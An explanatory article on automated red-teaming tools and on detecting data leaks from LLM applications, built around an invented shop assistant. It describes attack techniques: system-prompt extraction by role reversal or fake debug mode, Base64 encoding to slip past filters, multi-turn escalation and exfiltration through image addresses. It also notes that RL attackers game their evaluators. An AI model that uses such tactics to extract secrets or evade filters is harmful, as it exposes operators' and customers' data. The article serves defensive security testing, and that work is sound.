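# Automated red-teaming platforms for language models and the detection of information leaks

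## Information disclosure in language-model applications

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow its input. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and assistants that handle orders, email or code. These applications work with data that not every user should see. Information disclosure is the release of data to someone with no right to it, such as when a customer receives another customer's address or a stranger gets a chatbot to print a password. Automated red-teaming platforms search for these failures by sending an application many hostile inputs and checking its responses. The leaks they can find depend on where the data is stored and how it gets out.

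### One stream of text

A model keeps no memory between requests, so the application assembles its whole input again each time a user sends a message. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual components of that input: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. The system instructions, or system prompt, are the developer's directions to the model, and users normally don't see them. Retrieved content consists of documents that the application looks up because they seem relevant to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tools are functions, such as a database lookup, that ordinary code runs when the model outputs a request for them. The result is then added to the input.

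Software then marks each part of the input with a role label ("system", "user", "tool") and converts everything, including the labels, into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The model computes each new token from everything earlier in the sequence, and nothing in that computation guarantees that "system" text takes priority over "user" text or that any passage will be kept out of the output. A well-built database application sends commands and customer data separately, so the database doesn't run a command that a customer types into the surname field. A language model receives instructions and data together in one sequence. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes role labels as conventions with no architectural separation behind them.

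Model developers try to compensate for this in training by giving the model many examples of conflicting instructions and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. The system prompt ranks above the user, and the user ranks above any retrieved document. Wallace and colleagues, who formalised this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, showed that such training makes models more robust. However, the training produces a learned tendency that can fail when an attack looks unlike the training examples. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite Ye and colleagues (2026), who trace many failures to role confusion, in which models infer a passage's source from its style, regardless of its label. As a result, a model can give a user who writes like a developer some of a developer's authority.

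### Five disclosures from one assistant

Larkfield, an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances, runs a customer-service assistant. The system prompt sets the tone, describes three tools for looking up orders, tracking parcels and issuing refunds, and bars the model from refunding more than £40 without asking a member of staff. A developer has also pasted the access key for the courier's tracking service into the prompt. The assistant searches a store of manuals and returns policies, where somebody has misfiled a confidential memo about a kettle that Larkfield may have to recall. The model comes from an outside provider, which trained it largely on text from the web.

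Suppose a customer persuades the assistant to recite its system prompt. Larkfield stores this text and sends it to the model with every request, so no access check stands between the prompt and the user. An instruction to keep the prompt confidential doesn't add one, because it is only more text in the model's input. Larkfield could put a filter outside the model that compares each reply with the prompt and blocks close matches. This should catch a verbatim copy but may miss a translation or a loose paraphrase.

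The courier's key leaks along with the prompt's wording, but the mistake was giving the model the key before any conversation started. The model only has to request a parcel's location. Larkfield's server can store the key and attach it to the request that goes to the courier. Prompting then cannot extract the key from the model, because the model never receives it.

Larkfield's order database holds other customers' records. If the lookup tool accepts any order number the model passes to it, a customer can enter another customer's order number and read that person's name and address. The tool's code should check that the order belongs to the logged-in account, taking the customer's identity from the login session and never from the conversation. This check works every time, so training the model to refuse suspicious requests is a poor substitute for it.

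The recall memo can leak even when the customer has no bad intent. Someone asks whether the kettle is safe, the search step ranks the memo as highly relevant, and the model summarises it. Because Larkfield keeps the memo in its document store, the control belongs in the search. The application should remove any results the customer may not see before passing the rest to the model. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a security vendor's guide, describes both this risk and a related one, in which a system confuses the contexts of two users in the same organisation and gives one the other's data.

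Memorised training data differs from the other information that can leak because Larkfield never had it. The provider holds it somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model can retain particular sequences from its training text word for word, though it doesn't store the text as a database would. According to *LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, a personal guide by jinnu92, the sequences most at risk are those that occur many times in the training text, are highly distinctive, or follow a predictable lead-in. The guide explains the mechanism adequately but doesn't measure it. The provider should have removed or masked personal data and credentials before training. Larkfield can filter replies for text that looks like card numbers or keys, but otherwise has to rely on what the provider did.

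Ordinary engineering by Larkfield would have prevented the leaks of the key, the neighbour's record and the memo, however badly the model behaved. Larkfield has only partial defences against leaks of the prompt's wording and the memorised data.

### Injection, jailbreaking and leakage

Writers often conflate prompt injection, jailbreaking and leakage. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an instruction its developer did not authorise. In Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' formal definition, the model has an original task, *t*ₒ, usually set by the system prompt, and an injection succeeds if the model completes some other task, *t*ᵢ, instead. In their example, a model told to summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives inside something the model processes, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Jailbreaking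 means getting a model to produce content that its safety rules forbid. Leakage is an outcome in which data reaches somebody who should not have it.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues class it as a subset of injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, did the same in its 2025 entry on injection, as the programming site Real Python notes. Nayan and colleagues treat the two as different objectives. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, credits the security researcher Simon Willison with separating them in 2024. It distinguishes them by target, with injection exploiting the way an application handles outside data and jailbreaking exploiting the model's safety training. Separating them is more useful to anyone repairing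 a system, since the repairs go in different places.

On that view, prompt injection, jailbreaking and information disclosure can each occur without the others. In 2023 a car dealership's sales bot accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe after a customer told it to agree with anything he said. This was prompt injection, but the bot produced no forbidden content and revealed no secret. In 2024 members of a Telegram group bypassed the filters of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, to make fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift. This was only a jailbreak, because the tool was still doing its intended task of making pictures and the users obtained no private data.

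An application can leak information without anyone tricking it and without the language model being involved. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a chat interface that requested the list of available models whenever an ordinary user logged in. The response contained the system prompts that administrators had written for those models.

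Attackers often use an injection to cause a leak, and the same phrasing may also work as a jailbreak. But as Nayan and colleagues point out, success at one of these does not establish success at another. A tester who finds that an assistant will write poems about cheese on request has learned something about how well it follows its system prompt, but not whether it will reveal the courier's key.

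### The OWASP risk entries

Security teams commonly sort such findings by OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose 2025 edition has two entries on disclosure. The broader one, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, covers personal and financial details, health records, business secrets, credentials, legal documents, proprietary algorithms and training data. Its remedies include scrubbing data before training, giving each user and process access only to what it needs, and adding statistical noise so that nobody can reconstruct individual records. OWASP says a system prompt can also restrict which kinds of data the model returns, but warns that the model may not follow the restriction. Larkfield's neighbour, memo and memorised data all fall under this entry.

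OWASP's narrower entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, covers system prompts that contain information their developers did not mean to reveal. OWASP's examples include credentials, a bank chatbot's transaction limit, the criteria an application uses to reject requests, and the names and permissions of user roles.

In early August 2026, OWASP (2026) released a newer edition that replaces both. Sensitive information disclosure is still second, under the same number. System prompt leakage has become LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, the entry now covers everything the application gives the model but does not show the user, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. For Larkfield, that includes the refund tool's parameters as well as the prompt's opening paragraph. The old labels will remain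 in use for a while. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues organise their 2026 study around the 2025 entry, and OSV's July 2026 record of the Open WebUI flaw also cites it.

The new edition is also the first to weigh practitioners' votes against recorded incidents. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The two sources agree closely on sensitive information disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. They differ sharply on prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first but which would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.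 That may well be right, but a count of public reports doesn't distinguish attacks that defenders stopped from attacks that nobody noticed.

### Whether a leaked system prompt matters

In its 2025 entry, OWASP argues that developers should treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. One reason is that the prompt is hard to keep secret. Even without the exact wording, a user can work out most of the restrictions by sending messages and watching the replies. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also note that public collections on GitHub hold the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products.

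OWASP's other reason is that the harm comes from relying on a model to enforce a rule it cannot reliably enforce, rather than from the leak itself. If the code of Larkfield's refund tool enforces the £40 refund limit, a customer who reads about the limit in the prompt gains almost nothing. But if the limit is only stated in the prompt, a persistent customer may get the model to exceed it without ever seeing the text.

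Others think leaks are more serious than this suggests. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the system prompt a critical piece of intellectual property, because it holds the operating logic and task instructions that distinguish one service from another built on the same model, and a copyist can reproduce them at almost no cost. OWASP's argument does not really answer this, since a prompt that contains no passwords can still represent months of work.

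Li and colleagues also hold that a stolen prompt helps with later attacks, and they propose a way to measure the help, which they call adversarial utility:

Adversarial utility = ASR(with the extracted prompt) − ASR(without it)

The attack success rate (ASR) is here the share of follow-on attacks that succeed, such as attempts to hijack the application's task by indirect injection. This is the right quantity to measure. Li and colleagues tested one chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, and six agents that operate graphical interfaces. They report average improvements in adversarial utility over rival extraction methods of 6.0% for the chatbot and 30.5% for the agents. Because these results compare methods of stealing a prompt, they do not show how much more an attacker gains with a stolen prompt than without one.

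OWASP has moved some way towards this view. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry presents exposure as an amplifier of other risks. An attacker who knows the rules can aim an injection better, and a list of tools supplies targets. Severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and what relies on its staying hidden. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, includes a scenario that shows why the argument is hard to settle. A support chatbot's prompt contains the code that marks premium customers, and an attacker extracts it and poses as one of them. The leak supplied the code, but the code was useful only because the application accepted a customer's claim about his own status.

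Practice is equally divided over whether system prompts need to be kept secret. The Open WebUI flaw exposed system prompts, and OSV's record mentions no other exposed data, yet it received a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, with the effect on confidentiality rated high. Anthropic, however, has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since 2024, and xAI posted those of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in 2025. Both companies lose little by publishing their prompts because they sell access to their own models, while a small firm whose whole product is a well-made prompt on top of someone else's model has more to protect.

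Separating the two kinds of harm resolves much of the disagreement. Larkfield could ask what would happen if it published its prompt on its website. If it would first have to cancel the courier's key, or if it would lose control of refunds, it already has a vulnerability, whether or not the prompt has leaked. Once those problems are fixed, a leak could still expose commercially valuable wording and give an attacker some help. Those harms are real, but nobody can judge their size from a report that an assistant "leaked its system prompt" without reading what the prompt contained.

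### Automated red teaming

In security work, a red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Automated red teaming uses software for the repetitive part of this work. A platform supplies adversarial inputs, sends them to the target (a bare model or a complete application) and decides which responses count as failures, using either fixed rules or a second model as judge. People still choose the target and define what it must not disclose. They also choose the point of access, which limits what the platform can find. For example, a platform that only chats with Open WebUI could run for weeks without finding the flaw in its login request.

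## How automated platforms build and run their tests

In an automated platform, an attacker supplies hostile inputs and an evaluator judges the replies. Platforms differ most in the attacker, which can be a fixed list of prompts or a language model that responds to each refusal with a different prompt.

Four tools represent most of the range of automated platforms. garak is a free scanner that NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. PyRIT is a framework that Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote for its own work. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team used the framework in more than 100 operations. Promptfoo runs tests from a configuration file that developers can keep beside their code. The company Giskard sells a scanner for conversational agents.

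### One scan from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield's engineers scan their shopping assistant with garak. The tool sends prompts to the assistant and analyses its responses. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets to it and analysing the responses.

The engineers first choose what to connect garak to. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's main page, lists connectors for the major model providers and a general one for any web address that returns plain text or JSON, a common data format. Larkfield could connect garak to the provider's bare model, which has no system prompt, tools or documents, or to the address behind its own chat window, so that each message passes through Larkfield's server and includes everything the server adds. The engineers choose the chat window, but on a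 test copy of the site with invented customers, because a successful attack on the live refund tool would pay out real money.

Next they write down what the assistant is for and what it must not reveal. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy cannot fail, because nobody has defined failure. Larkfield's policy covers the system prompt, the courier's key, other customers' records and any document marked internal. An attacker that writes its own prompts needs such a list, though stored prompts don't use it. garak's Agent Breaker probe (garak calls a single test a probe) reads a short file describing the application's purpose and tools. If the file names no tools, the probe asks the assistant which tools it has. This saves the tester from listing them, but the probe will miss any tool the assistant doesn't mention.

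The engineers then choose tests. According to NVIDIA's page, garak runs every probe by default, but the reference documentation marks some probes as inactive. The prompt-extraction probe is active, as are short versions of the training-data tests. Agent Breaker is inactive, and so is GOAT, which holds a whole conversation with the target. A default scan of Larkfield's assistant would therefore omit the two probes best able to adapt to it, so the engineers have to switch them on.

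By default, garak sends each prompt ten times, according to NVIDIA. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once can work the next time. If a prompt produces a leak on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one leak.

Garak writes each reply to a report file as it arrives, along with the prompt and settings, and later adds the score. It copies apparent failures into a separate "hit log". Larkfield should guard both files, because a successful leak test puts leaked data in them. Users can also have garak upload its findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a community archive, but those findings should not include a working courier key.

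An evaluator scores the replies. To test for prompt extraction, garak measures how much of the system prompt reappears in the reply, so it needs a copy of that prompt.

garak finishes with a web page that groups the results by risk category and lists the probes with the most successes first. The category labels are less standard than they look. garak tags its prompt-extraction probe with LLM01, OWASP's code for prompt injection. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure* links the equivalent test to LLM07, OWASP's 2025 code for system prompt leakage. Larkfield's manager could look for prompt leaks under LLM07 in garak's report and wrongly conclude that there were none.

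### Testing the model or the whole assistant

The choice of target determines which of Larkfield's five possible leaks a scan can find.

| Possible leak | Test of the bare model | What a test of the whole assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | Works if the tester supplies the prompt | A copy of the real prompt, for comparison |
| Courier's access key | Works if the supplied prompt contains a key | The key, or a made-up one in its place |
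| Another customer's record | Cannot find it | Two accounts whose data the tester knows |
| Confidential recall memo | Cannot find it | A list of forbidden documents, and questions that make the search return them |
| Memorised training data | Works | Nothing extra, though Larkfield's filters may hide the result |

garak's prompt-extraction probe is mainly a test of the bare model. According to garak's documentation, the probe takes sample system prompts from two public datasets, 50 of them by default. It gives each one to the model as though a developer had written it, then tries a set of extraction techniques. The result shows how readily this model gives up system prompts in general. Larkfield can replace the samples with its own prompt, because the source of the prompts is a setting.

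Running the same probe against Larkfield's website could mislead the engineers. Larkfield's server adds the real system prompt to every request, but the evaluator still compares replies with the sample, so the assistant could recite its real prompt word for word and get a low score.

The training-data probes also suit a bare model. garak has two versions, which use passages from novels, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. One hides a name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in. The other supplies the start of a passage and checks whether the model continues it correctly. A correct continuation is fairly good evidence of memorisation, at least for a long passage. A correct name is weaker evidence, because a model can sometimes guess it from the context. Neither version tests for private individuals' data, so reciting a novel does not show that a model has memorised anyone's address.

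A test of the whole assistant can also miss weaknesses in the model. If Larkfield's output filter blocks every reply that contains the system prompt, the scan finds no leak even though the model recited the prompt. Larkfield's customers are safe as long as the filter works. Testing the model separately would show the engineers how much they rely on that filter.

### Stored prompts and automatic variations

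The simplest attacker is a list of prompts that have worked before. Escape's *Information Disclosure*, documentation for a commercial scanner, describes prompts that ask for the hidden text directly, reverse the roles of user and assistant, or pretend the model is in debugging mode. garak keeps its extraction techniques in a file and combines them with the sample system prompts.

Such lists take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. If Larkfield rewrites its system prompt on Monday, it can send Friday's list again and compare the results. However, a list only covers weaknesses that its writers thought of. They had never heard of Larkfield, so the list contains no prompts about the kettle memo and none that quote a neighbour's order number.

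Lists also go stale, which Derczynski and colleagues call dataset rot. Developers fix the weaknesses that a published list exposes, and the list itself may end up in the text used to train later models. Scores then improve while a shrinking share of the list resembles current attacks. A clean result on an old list may mean only that the model's provider has seen the list.

Platforms automatically vary each stored prompt to produce more tests. The components that do this are called "buffs" in garak and converters in PyRIT. They put a prompt into lower case, paraphrase it, translate it into another language and back, or encode it in a scheme such as Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoding can defeat a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, because those phrases no longer appear in the text but the model can still decode the request.

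AG2's *Prompt Leakage Probing* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale. AG2, an open-source project for building agents, set up a fictional car company's sales assistant and gave it a confidential pricing strategy. A testing agent writes prompts for a chosen scenario, such as a plain question or one encoded in Base64, and sends them to the assistant. This setup is close to what Larkfield needs, because the tester knows exactly which information is secret.

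More capable models can be easier to attack with encoded prompts. In NVIDIA's sample results, ChatGPT was vulnerable to many of them, while an older and weaker model, text-babbage-001, was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoding, probably because it couldn't decode the rest. Both models are long out of date, but the example shows why testers need to repeat a test on a model's successor even if the earlier model passed.

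Variations change how a request is written but not its aim, as when a request for the system prompt is encoded in Base64. They also multiply the traffic, so a hundred prompts in six versions, sent ten times each, come to 6,000 messages. None of these messages mentions an order, as a customer's message might.

garak can search for new attack strings as well. One of the methods it includes, GCG, adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request and changes it piece by piece until a model complies. The search needs access to the model's internal numbers, so testers usually run it on an open model and then try the result on their own target. Derczynski and colleagues describe these strings as highly transferable, citing the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, but developers have had three years to train against them.

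### Attackers that write their own prompts

A language model can write attacks for a particular application. garak's Agent Breaker gives an attacking model the description of the target's tools and prompts it to find a likely weakness in each and write a request that would exploit it. For Larkfield's order lookup, the weakness might be that the tool accepts any order number. The attacking model would then write a message in which an apparently ordinary customer asks about somebody else's order. If the assistant refuses, the attacking model uses the refusal to improve the request, making up to five attempts per tool by default.

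This approach can find leaks that no stored list covers, but it depends on the information the tester provides. An attacker that doesn't know a second customer's order number has to guess one. The evaluator needs the same information, because otherwise it can't tell whether a name and address in a reply belong to the tester or to another customer. In Agent Breaker, the model that writes the attacks also checks whether they worked, so Larkfield's engineers should confirm a reported leak against the order database before acting on it.

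garak's documentation describes Agent Breaker as a multi-turn probe, but every turn opens a new conversation. The attacker remembers earlier attempts, while the assistant starts afresh each time. Agent Breaker therefore can't find a leak that depends on leading the assistant there gradually, such as by discussing refunds in general, then the rules, then their exact wording.

GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) is built for that kind of attack. Researchers at Meta developed the method, and garak and Promptfoo have adopted it. In garak's version, the attacker takes four steps at each turn: it notes how the target responded, considers what that means for its goal, picks a technique, and writes the next message. The target receives only that message. Sauter's *Introducing GOAT* describes a three-step version for Promptfoo.

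With garak's default settings, a GOAT scan takes its goals from a public set of harmful requests, allows five exchanges for each, and scores the result as a jailbreak, so it doesn't test for leaks. Larkfield can supply its own goals, such as obtaining the refund rules. It also has to adjust the scoring, because an evaluator that looks for dangerous content may not flag a reply that quotes a refund policy.

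Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the project's home page, names Crescendo and TAP among the tool's conversational attacks. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates, while TAP develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. BCG X's *Single and Multi-Turn Attacks*, a tutorial for the testing tool ARTKIT, tests a fictional chatbot's system prompt with both single messages and full conversations. Using both is sensible because a chatbot that refuses a blunt request may still comply over several turns.

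Conversational attacks take more computation than stored prompts because each exchange can involve three models (attacker, target and judge). Two runs also rarely produce the same conversation, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. The provider may also block the test. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because Cohere's service rejected the toxic prompts that their attacker wrote. If a platform records such rejections as safe replies, it will overstate the target's safety.

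### Attackers that learn from experience

Agent Breaker and GOAT learn only within a scan, by rereading their earlier attempts. Other attackers carry what they learn into later scans. An early example in garak is GPT-2, a small model that Derczynski and colleagues trained on conversations in which people got a chatbot to misbehave. It imitates the human side of those conversations, and testers can retrain it on garak's hit logs. Derczynski and colleagues suggest it could be used to elicit leaks of private information, but NVIDIA's page lists toxic output as its only supported goal.

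*Just Ask* (2026) applies learning directly to system prompts. Its attacker is a code agent, a language model that can write and run programs, and it has no more access to the target than an ordinary user. It starts without handwritten prompts or labelled examples and finds out by trial which extraction strategies work. The difficulty is deciding when to repeat a strategy that has worked and when to try one that it has barely tested. Just Ask uses a method called Upper Confidence Bound, which in its standard form gives each strategy *i* a score:

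score(*i*) = success rate of *i* + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the total number of attempts so far, *n*ᵢ is the number that used strategy *i*, and *c* sets how strongly the attacker favours exploration. The attacker uses the strategy with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 attempts, role-play has succeeded in 18 of 60 attempts and translation in 1 of 5. With *c* set to 1, role-play scores 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 and translation scores 0.20 + 0.96 = 1.16. The attacker tries translation next, despite its lower success rate, because five attempts are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If translation keeps failing, its score falls and the attacker returns to role-play.

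Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the attacker model itself. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the evaluator scores the reply. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. After many rounds, the attacker may write prompts that no person would have thought of, and it can still do so against a new target.

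The method has two well-known weaknesses. One is that the attacker learns to satisfy the evaluator, whether or not anything has leaked. If the evaluator accepts any string that looks like an access key, the attacker can score well by getting the assistant to invent keys. The other is that the attacker's attempts tend to become less varied during training, because it keeps repeating whatever works. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022), the attacker that provoked the most offensive replies also wrote the least varied questions. Designers can reward variety as well as success, but training still takes a very large number of attempts, which is practical for a company that develops models but much less so for a retailer.

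### What the four tools test for

All four tools can test for prompt leakage, but some need more preparation than others. garak has the ready-made probe described above. Giskard has one in which an agent tries to extract the system prompt, instructions or configuration through conversation. Promptfoo's 2025 documentation listed a dedicated prompt-extraction test. PyRIT organises its scans into scenarios, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes as reusable packages of attack strategies, datasets and scoring. A December 2025 copy of Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* lists "leakage" as one of seven strategies in a scenario for harmful content, alongside hate and violence. To test whether Larkfield's refund rules leak, a tester would have to write that objective.

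Garak checks for leaks of personal data with the memorisation tests and a group of probes for covert exfiltration. The exfiltration probes test whether a model will put private information from a conversation into output that sends it to an outside server, for example in the address of an image that the user's browser loads. A scan can show that the model writes such output, but whether the browser loads the image depends on the application. Giskard's *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025), the release notes for its commercial Hub, lists separate categories for extracting training data and for exfiltrating private data. Promptfoo's 2025 documentation distinguished personal data that the model reveals directly from data that it reaches through a database or another user's session.

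Retrieved documents get less attention. garak's published list has no probe for a document store, although Agent Breaker could attack one if Larkfield described the search function as a tool. PyRIT can do the same once a tester writes the goal. Promptfoo advertises tests for retrieval systems, and its 2025 documentation included one for stealing documents from them. None of these tools can identify the kettle memo as confidential unless Larkfield specifies that it is.

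Access between users is the hardest of the four to test through conversation. Derczynski and colleagues exclude weak access controls from garak's scope and recommend using garak alongside other security tools. Promptfoo's 2025 documentation listed tests for requests that reach another user's records and for data that leaks between sessions. Larkfield can also test this without a language model. An engineer can log in as one invented customer and call the order lookup directly with another customer's order number. If the lookup returns the record, Larkfield has found the flaw.

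These tools change quickly, so old comparisons are unreliable. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues described Giskard's framework as small and not focused on security, but by September 2025 Giskard was advertising more than 40 attack probes. Cankurt's *Garak*, a review on a software-security site, reports that garak added GOAT and Agent Breaker in version 0.15.0. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT's version 1.0.0 added techniques from garak, renamed core concepts and dropped compatibility with earlier versions.

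### Commercial platforms

Several commercial products package the open-source tools. Microsoft (2025) describes its AI Red Teaming Agent, part of the Foundry development platform, as a service that uses PyRIT to test models and agents with more than 20 attack strategies. The risks it covers include privacy leaks. Its new features were still in public preview in November 2025. NVIDIA similarly sells a service, NeMo Auditor, that uses garak to run its tests (NVIDIA, *View Probes and Other Plugins*). Both products give buyers an easier interface, but the attacks may be the same as those in the free tools.

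Giskard says its Hub uses autonomous agents that converse with the target and adapt as they go. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming* describes scans in several languages, which would help a company with customers abroad. By contrast, Derczynski and colleagues reported in 2024 that garak's probes were only in English.

These are the sellers' own descriptions, and a count of probes or strategies is a poor guide to quality, since forty probes could test forty different weaknesses or just reword the same request. Escape attaches the full prompt and raw web traffic to each result, which is more useful to buyers because they can check what the scanner sent and what came back.

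### Who owns the tools

Larger companies have bought several testing firms since 2025. The security company Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 28 April that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* later reported that the purchase was complete and that Protect AI's technology would go into Prisma AIRS, a product that combines red teaming with protection for running applications. Zscaler (2025), another security company, announced on 3 November that it had acquired SPLX and would add SPLX's automated red teaming to its platform.

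OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because the buyer develops models. OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not disclosed. The deal had not yet closed at that point, but according to a notice dated 16 March in Promptfoo's code repository, the company has joined OpenAI. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) announced it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

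OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo raises a question of independence, because the tool compares OpenAI's models with those of its competitors and OpenAI gains if its own models do well. Even without falsifying results, OpenAI could write tests for a rival's weaknesses before tests for its own, or choose default settings that suit its own models. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter article, argues that developers trusted the tool because no model company owned it, and points out that OpenAI has announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform.

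Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool will remain open source and keep supporting many providers. They say more than 350,000 developers have used it. The promise offers users some protection, because anyone can inspect the published code, keep an old version or start a separate one. It offers less protection against neglect, since outsiders can't easily replace a paid team that stops writing certain tests.

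Similar conflicts of interest existed before this purchase. Microsoft and NVIDIA release their own models, and Microsoft's team used PyRIT on the company's Phi-3 models before their release. Palo Alto Networks has the opposite incentive, since it sells protection against the failures its scanner reports. TinyFish's case against OpenAI is based on incentives, and it would take evidence of skewed results to show that the purchase has done any harm.

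TinyFish reports that Promptfoo's default evaluator for red teaming runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. garak's documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills more than one role may miss failures. If Larkfield's assistant also runs on GPT-5, Promptfoo's default settings go against that advice. Larkfield can have another developer's model rescore a sample of the stored transcripts, and its engineers can then read the cases where the two evaluators disagree.

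## How a leak is detected and what the reported rates mean

After a scan, Larkfield's engineers have thousands of stored replies, each with a verdict from an evaluator. The evaluator may search for an exact string, look for patterns, compare the reply with the real system prompt, or use a second model to classify the reply. Any of these methods can flag a safe reply (a false alarm) or miss a real leak. Because most replies in a typical scan are safe, false alarms can outnumber real leaks even when the false alarm rate is low.

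### Exact match of a canary

A canary is a unique, made-up string that the tester plants where it should stay secret. Larkfield could put a random string in place of the courier's key on its test site and search every reply for it. In their audit of 363 models, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character canary in the system prompt, told the model to protect it, and counted a leak only if a reply contained the exact string.

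A match by chance is practically impossible, because 62 letters and digits are available for each position, giving 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes. The realistic false alarm is an echo, in which the model repeats a canary that the attacker already knew and typed. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues prevented this by replacing the code with a placeholder in everything their software returned to the attacking agent.

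Misses are more common, because a model might reveal half the code, spell it backwards or encode it, and an exact search would find nothing. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues accept this limit and left a partial leak from one Xiaomi model out of their count. A tester can catch some of these cases by also searching for fragments, reversed text and common encodings. Translation is less of a problem, because a model that translates its prompt will usually copy a random string unchanged.

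A canary also detects a leak only if the leaked text includes the spot where the tester planted it. If Larkfield puts one at the end of its prompt and the assistant recites the refund rules but stops before the end, the search finds nothing. It works better to plant a different canary in each part of the prompt, each confidential document and each invented customer's record. The string that turns up then identifies the source of the leak.

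How the prompt describes a string may also affect how carefully the model guards it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that their code had no stated purpose, and that a model might guard a credit-card number more carefully. Larkfield should therefore describe its canary in the prompt as the courier's key, just as the real prompt describes the real key.

### Patterns for credentials and personal data

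When testers don't know what might leak, as with memorised training data, they can look for text in the expected format using regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "sixteen digits in groups of four". Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, citing Tapwal and colleagues (2026), mention that machine-generated credentials typically have recognisable identifier patterns and high entropy, meaning that the characters follow no predictable order.

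Plenty of harmless text has the same format as sensitive data. The assistant may invent a key, quote Larkfield's own phone number, or repeat an email address that the customer typed earlier. A parcel number can look as random as an access key. Card numbers contain a check digit calculated from the other digits. Checking it rules out most random numbers, but about one in ten still passes.

Pattern matching misses information with no fixed format. "The woman at number 12 who returned the red kettle" could identify a neighbour without containing anything a regular expression would flag. A phone number written out in words could do the same. A list of common names would catch some of these replies, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

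Larkfield has a better option on its test site. It invented the customers, so the evaluator can search for their exact names, addresses and order numbers. The engineers have no such list for memorised data, so they would have to check whether a plausible name and address belong to a real person before calling them a leak.

Some evaluators look for words that suggest refusal or compliance instead of the secret itself. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how this fails. One Giskard check treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak check looked for a certain label followed by a colon, and passed a reply that had the label but no colon. Both were jailbreak tests on 2024 versions of the tools. A leak test that treated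 "confidential" as a sign of refusal would make the same mistake with a reply that began "My confidential instructions are as follows".

### Similarity to the real system prompt

To detect a leaked system prompt, an evaluator can measure how much of the real prompt appears in the reply. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) uses two rules. The strict rule counts a success only if every sentence of the prompt appears exactly in the extracted text. Because it checks each sentence separately, an added introduction or numbering doesn't cause a miss, but a changed capital letter or an extra space does. The looser rule requires at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order.

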